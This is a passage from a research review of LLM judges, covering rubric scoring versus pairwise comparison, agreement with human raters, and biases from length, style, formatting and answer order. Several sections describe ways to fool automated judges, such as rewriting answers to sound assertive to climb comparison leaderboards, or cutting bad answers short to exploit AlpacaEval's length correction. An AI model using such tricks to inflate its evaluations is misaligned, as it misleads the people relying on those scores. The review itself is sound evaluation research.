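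The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write all the answers at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate, which differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with a detailed rubric or compared the three possible pairs without the rubric. The researchers then checked whether the results recovered the intended order.

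| | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the higher-level answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row pools all the judgments on each task, about 17 for each pair of levels. A majority of 17 independent votes, each right 67% of the time, is right about 93% of the time, so a single lawyer's comparison was much less reliable than 0.908 suggests. Pooling helped the rubric scores little because they gave the right order only slightly more often than chance.

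GPT-5.4 judged the same answers in both formats, and it too recovered the intended order better by comparing. Yang, Chen and colleagues found that all eight models they tried had a higher win rate when comparing. They also measured how closely a model's ranking of the three levels matched the lawyers' ranking in the same format. The average correlation for GPT-5.4 was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.611 and 0.242. The rubric correlations are low partly because the lawyers' own rubric ranking was close to random, so a model can't be expected to match it.

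The reason comparison did better is less clear, because the lawyers who scored had a rubric and the lawyers who compared did not. The rubrics mostly list points that an answer should cover, and answers from the three levels often covered the same ones. On individual criteria, answers from different levels got equal points about three quarters of the time. Nobody gave an answer a single overall score, which might have picked up the depth and nuance that the rubrics missed.

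GPT-5.4 also had trouble with the rubrics' deductions, which subtract points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. It gave higher-level answers more points for their content, but its deductions cancelled out the gain. Its rubric ranking improved substantially when the researchers ignored the deductions, so part of the apparent weakness of scoring came from how this model applied them.

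Length also complicates the result, because the better answers were usually longer and a person comparing two answers can see at once which is longer. The researchers had the lower-level answers rewritten to reverse the length difference, and some of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. That would leave about 6 of the original 17 percentage points, not far from the rubric scores' 4, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. Favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because a legal answer that deals with more exceptions has to be longer.

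The quality levels are artificial too. The instructions given to Claude raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers are often strong on some qualities and weak on others. Nagl points out that real answers differ in which legal issues they address, and that rubrics are designed to capture this. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 compare pairs to confirm that the levels were distinguishable, which may have favoured levels that are easy to tell apart in comparisons.

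Nagl compares this study with another, in which GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four final exams at US law schools. With only a simple prompt, GPT-5's scores had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 with the professor's grades. With the professor's rubric, the correlations rose to 0.78 to 0.93. Comparing answers in pairs with the same rubric did no better.

The studies' results probably differ because some rubrics matched the standard better than others. A professor's rubric describes what that professor gives marks for, so it gives the judge a lot of information about the grades it has to predict. The rubrics for the law-firm tasks came from a different source than the six qualities that defined the levels. If this explanation is right, the lawyers' results are evidence against scoring with a rubric that leaves out what matters, and weaker evidence against scoring in general.

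### What agreement with people can't establish

All of these tests except the study of law-firm tasks treat human ratings as the standard, so a judge can get credit for sharing people's mistakes. Nagl cites research in which law graders gave higher marks to longer answers, more legible handwriting and more legal jargon, and gave grades closer to one they had already seen. A judge that prefers long answers will agree with such graders more often than one that ignores length. If one format makes both people and models pay more attention to length, their agreement will rise without any gain in accuracy.

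Results also depend on how many people set the human standard. Seventeen US law professors graded the same essays in 1968 without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. A judge that agrees only moderately with one grader may agree more closely with a panel's average, so studies that use different numbers of raters are hard to compare.

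People also disagree more when the criterion is subjective. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences, agreement among the raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 for positivity and 0.68 for toxicity. The LLM judges' scores were also further from the human average on toxicity. Some of that extra distance may be the judges' error, and some may arise because the human raters themselves disagreed.

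Human verdicts can change, too. When a rater on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them of something false.

*NLG Evaluation* (2026), an overview of how researchers assess generated text, warns that crowd workers may cheat by having an LLM do their rating. If they do, agreement between a model's judgments and these "human" ratings would show only that one model resembles another.

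The choice of human standard can change which format looks better. Across all 232 papers in Huang and Zhou's sample, direct rating agreed with reviewers more closely than Elo did. Huang and Zhou found citation counts for 126 of these papers, and Elo had a correlation of 0.308 with citations, compared with 0.238 for direct rating and 0.568 for the reviewers' own scores. But Elo also agreed more closely with reviewers on these 126 papers, so the reversal may be due to which papers had citation data. The differences between the formats are too small for either result to be a firm reason to choose one.

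### How often researchers check their judges

Many researchers use a judge without testing it on their own texts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that fewer than 8% of studies that use an LLM judge validate it against human judgment, but the figure means something different in their source, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026).

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers published at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 3,334 dealt with generating text, and 679 of those used an LLM judge. The researchers found that 254 papers checked the judge against people, which is 37.4% of the papers that used a judge and 7.6% of all the papers on generating text.

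So more than a third of the papers with a judge validated it, rather than fewer than one in twelve. The count is approximate because it relies on automatic extraction, which human readers agreed with on 88.9% of a sample of 90 papers. It would also miss any paper that relies on someone else's earlier test of the same judge, though such a test helps only if the texts, the criterion and the prompt are similar.

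Even by the corrected figure, most judges are unchecked, and their use has grown quickly. Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, overtaking the 43% that used human evaluation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM judges too early, before properly testing whether the judges measure what they should and do so consistently.

Another 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but didn't report how well the two agreed. In about three quarters of these papers, the judge and the raters evaluated at least one of the same criteria, so the researchers already had much of what they needed to check agreement with little extra work.

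Most existing checks against human ratings cover overall quality or correctness. In 70 papers that Yang, Feldhus and colleagues had people read closely, model judges agreed fairly well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were about 0.4 or lower and varied widely between studies. A judge's agreement with people on overall quality is therefore weak evidence that it can score coherence.

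## Experiments that change a text's style but not its quality

A judge may agree with people because both favor something irrelevant, such as length, so agreement doesn't show why the judge prefers a text. To find out what affects a judge's verdict, researchers edit a feature that shouldn't count, leave the rest of the text alone and check whether the verdict changes. They often need no new human ratings, because the judge's verdict before the edit serves as the baseline.

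Suppose a judge gives "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" a 4 out of 5. A researcher changes the sentence to "It is beyond dispute that ice floats because it is less dense than water" and has the judge score it again. The explanation is no better, so a judge that now gives it a 5 is rewarding confident wording. In pairwise comparison, the researcher can show the judge both versions, and the right verdict is a tie. The researcher can also pair the original sentence with a better answer, then make only the original sound more confident and check whether the verdict changes.

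### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi and colleagues tested both comparison and single-output scoring. Their judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families: two with 3 billion parameters, one with 70 billion and one with 72 billion. In comparisons, each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. In single-output scoring, it rated one answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers calculated the expected score.

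Other models rewrote the answers to sound assertive, wordy or flattering. The researchers told them to keep every fact and number and to leave mistakes uncorrected. One original answer gives the number of people who got on a bus as 15, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version repeats the wrong number and calls it "indisputable".

One set of tests used chatbots' answers to MT-Bench questions. Each judge first chose between two original answers. The researchers then rewrote the rejected answer and had the judge choose again. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges then chose the rewritten answer.

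| Style added to the losing answer | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Judge size made little difference. Averaged over the three styles, the judges flipped on 32% to 38% of comparisons and on 9% to 10% of the preferences derived from their scores.

The other tests used 400 requests with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing in bullet points or avoiding the word "yes". The judges' instructions were to assess only whether an answer followed the rules. The original answer and its rewritten version both followed all of them, so neither was better. The judges gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. In the comparisons, they tended to prefer the rewritten answers, although the rules did not concern tone.

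Tripathi and colleagues also converted verdicts on the MT-Bench answers into Elo ratings for six chatbots, then made the answers of the three lowest-rated ones more assertive. Those chatbots rose sharply in the ratings based on comparisons and moved less in those based on scores. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's rank on a leaderboard that relies on comparisons just by making its answers more assertive.

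### Whether fewer flips mean better judgment

A judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass both of these tests and still be useless, since it never flips its verdict and always ties equally good answers. Even a reasonable judge can seem less affected by style than it is if it scores only in whole numbers. If an assertive tone would raise an answer's score from 3.8 to 4.2, both round to 4 and the scores don't show the effect.

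The researchers counted most pairs as having identical scores, even though two expected scores are almost never exactly equal. They don't explain how, but they probably rounded the scores before comparing them, which would hide small effects of style.

Tied scores can also hide real differences in quality, as GPT-5's often did in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. When GPT-5 had to pick the better of two responses, comparing them achieved 61.2% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one, while scoring them separately achieved 21.1%. A format that misses real differences in quality will probably miss differences in style too, so its low flip rate doesn't show that it leads to good judgments.

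The leaderboard test has a similar weakness, because a ranking can be stable but wrong. The score-based ratings were harder to manipulate, but they placed GPT-4, which MT-Bench's human voters had ranked first, in the bottom three of the six chatbots.

Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues answers much of this objection. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. When both answers were written in a neutral style, judges could identify the better one by either scoring or comparison, especially when the other broke several rules. They then made the worse answer assertive. Comparison became much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring stayed about as accurate as before. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have failed this test with or without the assertive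 tone, so coarse scores can't explain the result.

This is the study's best evidence for single scores, but it covers only the two larger judges, one style and one kind of criterion. A judge can check formatting rules one by one without seeing another answer, but helpfulness and depth are harder to judge in isolation, so the advantage of single scores may not extend to them.

The MT-Bench flips are harder to interpret. Some of the benchmark's questions ask for creative writing or role play, where tone is part of the quality, so a changed verdict may be justified. The researchers also edited only the losing answers, so the test can detect a judge that favors a style but not one that penalizes it. If a judge penalizes flattery, adding it to a losing answer leaves that answer the loser, and the test records no flip.

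### Answers built to look better than they are

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the formats on answers that differed in quality. The first test set, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks more impressive. The second has 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdicts.

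| Judge | Misleading pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 60.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 69.4% | 52.3% |

Scoring was more accurate than comparison on the misleading pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 judged only 36.1% of the misleading pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that the impressive answers drew it to the wrong choice. The gap between the formats shrinks as the judges get stronger, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o.

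A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't fit the pattern, because it was more accurate when scoring texts than when comparing them on the ordinary pairs too. The difference between its two accuracies on the misleading pairs is uncertain, since the paper gives two different figures for its accuracy when comparing.

Ties may explain part of the reversal. The ordinary pairs include some that humans called ties, and the researchers used printed scores for the ordinary pairs but expected scores for the misleading ones. They therefore ran another test with expected scores on 358 fairly ordinary pairs that had no ties. Comparison still beat scoring by about 4 to 12 points for all four GPT judges. This fits the theory's other explanation for why comparison might do better, which is that seeing both texts improves the judgment itself.

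To find out what goes wrong on misleading pairs, the researchers read the explanations behind 100 incorrect comparisons. In 64, the judge correctly described the weakness of the answer it then chose. In one case, the instruction asked for a single example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other listed nine uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields. GPT-3.5 picked the list because it covered more.

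Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy called PRePair, in which the judge analyses each answer in a separate prompt and then uses both analyses to pick a winner. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 gained 3 points and GPT-4o almost nothing. On ordinary pairs, two of the judges did about as well with PRePair as with plain comparison, and the others did up to 3 points worse.

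Analyzing the answers in separate prompts seems to matter. When the models analyzed each answer in a single prompt that contained both, GPT-3.5 reached only 37.6% and GPT-4o-mini 68.7%. Zheng and colleagues had seen something similar in mathematics, where GPT-4 judged better after solving the problem in a prompt without the answers. PRePair needs an extra call for each text, but a developer can reuse the analyses, so ranking 100 answers takes 100 extra calls regardless of the number of comparisons.

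Ordinary reasoning before the verdict didn't help these judges much, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 63.0%. But it helped a newer model more in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), where telling Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 74% to 87% on comparisons of 200 pairs from LLMBar.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of length bias in 2023. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and added the reworded items to the original list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%, or 2 of the 23.

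Soumik also tested what a judge does when the extra length is useful. In 25 pairs, the shorter text was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length. In another 50, a model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. For these expanded answers, the bias score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

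| Judge | Bias towards the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the full answer over the cut one in at least 88% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore favored longer answers only when the extra text added content, while the other three also favored answers that were merely padded.

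Length bias matters most on leaderboards, because a developer can make a chatbot wordier with one line in its prompt. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its usual answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

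Their solution is a regression, a formula fitted to past verdicts that estimates how much each factor contributed to them:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(quality + φ × tanh(d) + difficulty)

The logistic function, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses, turns any number into a probability. "Quality" is the chatbot's general strength compared with the baseline. The variable d is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this chatbot. The tanh function levels off, so a large difference in length counts only slightly more than a moderate one. "Difficulty" accounts for requests on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

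After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 requests to get the length-controlled win rate. Suppose a chatbot has a quality of −0.4 and a φ of 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the difficulty term, the sum is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

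With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be brief or detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, although a gain of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, moved up 20 places.

The regression estimates what would happen if both answers were equally long, which isn't the same as removing the effect of padding. If a chatbot's long answers win because they include a step that the baseline leaves out, the regression may subtract part of that advantage as an effect of length. It also doesn't correct for any preference for lists or a confident tone, though Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add terms for these.

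The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut a chatbot's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the formula attributes the losses to length. With GPT-4's answers, this trick raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers added a penalty for large values of φ, which lowered it to 12.2%.

### Style bias in newer judges

Formatting can sway a judge more than length does. Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same kind of scale, the bias towards markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Because readers might find markdown clearer, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to measure human preference precisely,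 but the gap is large.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones. For each edit, the table shows how many verdicts in 100 changed, minus the number that changed when a judge got the same prompt twice.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
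|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

The 2026 judges penalize padding, but this shows only when the padding is in the better answer. In the worse answer, padding appears to have almost no effect on their verdicts. Tests that edit only the losing answer, such as Tripathi and colleagues' on MT-Bench, would therefore miss the penalty.

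Penalizing padding may not be a mistake. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, but both answers in these pairs were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces. The same doubt applies to the emotional versions. The model that wrote them turned a calculation about car prices into an angry rant, and a judge could reasonably prefer a calm explanation even if it is slightly less clear.

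Reasoning seems to make judges less easily swayed by misleading cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without a thinking mode on 1,000 benchmark items with such cues, for example a claim that most people prefer one answer. On average, verdicts stayed the same in 83% to 91% of cases without thinking and in 91% to 94% with it. These figures exclude the hardest cue, added length, for which judges without thinking kept their verdicts in only 74% of cases.

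Neither Soumik nor Lukassen and colleagues had the judges score single texts, so their results don't show whether style still affects recent models' comparisons more than their scores. The shrinking gap in Jeong and colleagues' results suggests that format may matter less for a strong judge, but that is an extrapolation from GPT-4o.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that judges of recorded speech still showed the gap. Comparisons consistently revealed a preference for louder clips and for clips with richer content, while single scores often changed little. Emotional delivery affected both formats. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, one judge gave it nearly the same score but chose the version with the silence in only 6.9% of comparisons. Comparison made the judge more sensitive to a small difference, whether or not that difference should affect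 the verdict.

### From edited texts to ordinary ones

The 35% flip rate applies when someone has deliberately rewritten the losing answer in a strong style, so it is not an error rate for ordinary comparisons. Estimating how often style misleads a judge in normal use also requires knowing how often the worse answer has the more appealing style. If that were true of 20% of pairs, and style reversed the verdict on 35% of those, style would make 7% of all verdicts wrong. If confident answers were usually more accurate, a preference for confidence could even help a judge pick the right answer.

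Studies of unedited text have the opposite problem, because style and quality vary together. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, but it may also have covered more of the article. After the models rewrote each summary to about 10% of the article's length, the longer one won 57% of the time. Length, or something that comes with it, therefore accounted for many of the verdicts. Those verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, because the limit also evened out how much each summary could cover.

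Norman and colleagues found that 21 judges showed almost no length bias on ordinary MT-Bench answers, with every value below 0.011 on their measure. They warn against applying the result elsewhere because it comes from one prompt and one way of measuring length.

The text a judge ordinarily sees also changes once developers know which features raise its scores. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length, the chatbots that lost the most places were open models trained on preference ratings. Some of their developers may have optimised for the leaderboard, so that the models learned to write at length. A bias that seldom mattered when researchers first tested the judge can then affect a large share of its verdicts.

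## Tests of whether a judge agrees with itself

Researchers can catch some of a judge's errors without knowing which text is better. If a judge must pick a winner and chooses A in one order and B in the other, one verdict must be wrong. Researchers look for such contradictions in four ways. They repeat a question, swap the order of a pair, look for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and check whether a judge's scores agree with its own comparisons.

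### Asking the same question again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. It measures the flip rate, the share of runs that don't give the most common verdict. If 40 of 50 runs pick A, 8 pick B and 2 call a tie, the flip rate is 20%. Two of those runs drawn at random would disagree more often, about a third of the time, because either could be one of the 10 that didn't pick A.

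The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Verdicts were steady on most questions, but 8 of the 29 had flip rates above 20% with each judge. The paired answers were close in quality by design, and both sets averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so the flip rates include any effect of position.

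At a temperature of 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. One question still split GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts evenly.

Voting over several runs also helps. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took three runs to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. But voting, like averaging scores, doesn't remove bias.

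Single scores varied too. When the judges scored the same answer 50 times, each score typically differed from that answer's average by about 0.6 points out of 10. So if one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9, each from a single run, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

A smaller test used two wordings of the comparison prompt on ten questions, with 20 runs per wording. The majority verdict changed on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a judge that is almost evenly split can produce a different majority in another 20 runs with the same prompt. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the two prompts differed in more than wording.

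### Swapping the order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 for position bias and found that it gave the same verdict whichever answer came first for 65.0% of pairs. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised this to 77.5%. They warned that the more consistent verdicts weren't necessarily more accurate, and that the examples could introduce new biases.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, evaluated 13 later models with a set of tests called SAGE. Each of its 650 questions has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were closer in quality.

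The table shows how often the two verdicts on a pair conflicted, including cases where the judge called a tie in only one order.

| Judge | Conflicts, easy version | Conflicts, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The last row comes from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders, so their figures include disagreement between people and don't fairly measure how often one person would change a verdict.

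A judge can also give conflicting verdicts by chance, without any position bias. Researchers tell the two apart by checking which position the judge picks when its verdicts conflict. If chance alone causes the conflicts, the judge should pick the first position both times about as often as it picks the second position both times.

In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries from SummEval in both orders, and its choice changed with the order in 908 cases. In 794 of these it picked whichever summary came second both times, and in one it picked whichever came first, an imbalance that chance can't explain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, and they were less one-sided. It favored the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

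A model with a strong bias on one task doesn't necessarily have the same bias on others. Norman and colleagues had 21 judges compare MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge. This measure can miss some bias, because a judge may favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others, and these preferences can cancel out.

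The same model can favour the first text in one task and the second in another. Brocai and Becker had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among the pairs where its verdict changed with the order, it chose the first text 97% of the time for the school texts and 3% of the time for the essays.

The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of similar length, once with the article above both summaries and once with it below them. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article, which was the first one when the article was at the top and the second when it was at the bottom.

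DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest example. It favoured the second position 3.6 times as often as the first when the article was at the bottom, but the first position 52 times as often as the second when the article was at the top.

Zarei and colleagues then let the judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut conflicts between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But two "equal" verdicts count as agreement, so a judge that always answered "equal" would have no conflicts. Some of the improvement may come from judges picking a winner less often.

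### Preferences that form a cycle

A judge can produce a cycle even if each of its verdicts is reasonable. Suppose three answers have these ratings, where 3 is best:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a judge rates three answers from 1 to 3 on accuracy, clarity and detail, in that order. A gets 3, 2 and 1, B gets 2, 1 and 3, and C gets 1, 3 and 2. If the judge prefers whichever answer is better on more qualities, A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and detail, and C beats A on clarity and detail. No ranking fits all three verdicts. If the judge added up the ratings instead, all three answers would tie at 6.

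Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This reduced conflicts between its verdicts on the two orders of a pair by 16.1%. Most of the inconsistency remained, but shifting criteria probably cause some of it.

Guessing also produces cycles. Three comparisons without ties have eight possible combinations of results, two of which are cycles, so a judge that guessed would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

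Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges of chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval requests. They averaged each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences contradicted each other on 4.0% of requests when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when the three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every test, not much better than guessing.

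Position bias was a major cause of the contradictions. It affected at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of requests. For GPT-4 Turbo, averaging the results from both orders of each pair, instead of using one random order, reduced the contradictions by 17% to 44%. Some remained even on requests where the order had changed none of its preferences.

The usual remedies had mixed effects. Having the judge reason before choosing reduced position bias but led to more contradictory preferences. Allowing ties made both problems worse, although an "equal" option combined with reflection had helped the judges in Zarei and colleagues' tests.

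When Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all requests, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the chatbots, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won about 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Small mismatches like this can reorder chatbots of similar quality. When each of the 20 was used in turn as the fixed baseline, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout.

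Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare the coherence of eight summaries for each of 30 SummEval articles, then looked for cycles within each article. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but a third to a half of the articles had at least one. The share of articles is higher because eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so even a 1% rate would produce about one cycle for every two articles.

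Repairing the cycles didn't make the rankings more accurate. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then compared the resulting ranking of the eight summarisation systems with the human ranking. The repaired ranking agreed with the human one on about one more pair of systems than a ranking by number of wins did for one judge, about one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two.

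SAGE also suggests that cycles are a smaller problem than order effects. Feng and colleagues had each judge compare 15 pairs per question in both orders, then calculated how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking that allows ties. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the average was 4.1. The two orders gave conflicting verdicts on 25.0% of the pairs, or 3.75 per question, and each conflict needs at least one change. That leaves about 0.3 changes per question for all other contradictions, including cycles.

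Zarei and colleagues likewise found cycles in at most 1.7% of the groups of three summaries where all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. In the worst cases, however, only 117 to 161 of 800 groups met that condition.

### Checking scores against comparisons

The two formats can give different results for the same pair of texts. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and human raters score responses from 1 to 7 and also compare them in pairs, then checked whether each pair's scores implied the same result as the direct comparison.

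| Result for a pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agreed | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie, the other a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Scoring and comparison gave different results on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these mismatches involved a tie. Reversals, in which a different text won under each format, were much rarer, and people produced more of them than GPT-3.5 did.

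People also seemed to weigh qualities differently when scoring responses than when comparing them. In one example, the people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The people scoring them gave the denser one a much lower score, partly because they thought it didn't follow the instructions.

Whether people scored or compared responses affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that each chose the best of 64 responses from the same model. One was trained on GPT-3.5's scores and the other on its comparisons. They measured each system's win rate against an older model, DaVinci-003. When people compared the responses, the system trained on comparisons beat the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores beat it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, that clear advantage disappeared,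 with gains of 4.3 points for the system trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measure such disagreements with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = conflicting pairs / all pairs

A pair conflicts if one text has the higher score but doesn't win the comparison, or if the scores tie but the comparison has a winner.

Rounding alone can cause a conflict. Suppose a judge would give two answers 72 and 78 on a 100-point scale. On a five-point scale, these are 3.6 and 3.9, which both round to 4. If the judge compares the answers and picks the second, the pair counts as a conflict, even though the judge's assessment of them hasn't changed. A 100-point scale would avoid the conflict. An expected score would also avoid it if the judge's probabilities for the five scores reflect the difference.

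But rounding can't reverse the order of two scores, so if a judge scores A above B and then picks B, there must be another cause.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 23.32% of pairs conflicted when it printed scores from 1 to 5. Using expected scores cut this to 17.08%, using a 100-point scale cut it to 17.94%, and using both cut it to 14.89%. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 27.95% to 22.60%. Rounding therefore explains part of the mismatch, but a good deal remains after a much finer scale removes most of the effect of rounding.

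A finer scale can also create conflicts. If a judge scores two answers 77 and 78 but calls them equal when comparing them, the conflict ratio includes a disagreement that hardly matters. Wang and colleagues recommend treating very small differences as ties.

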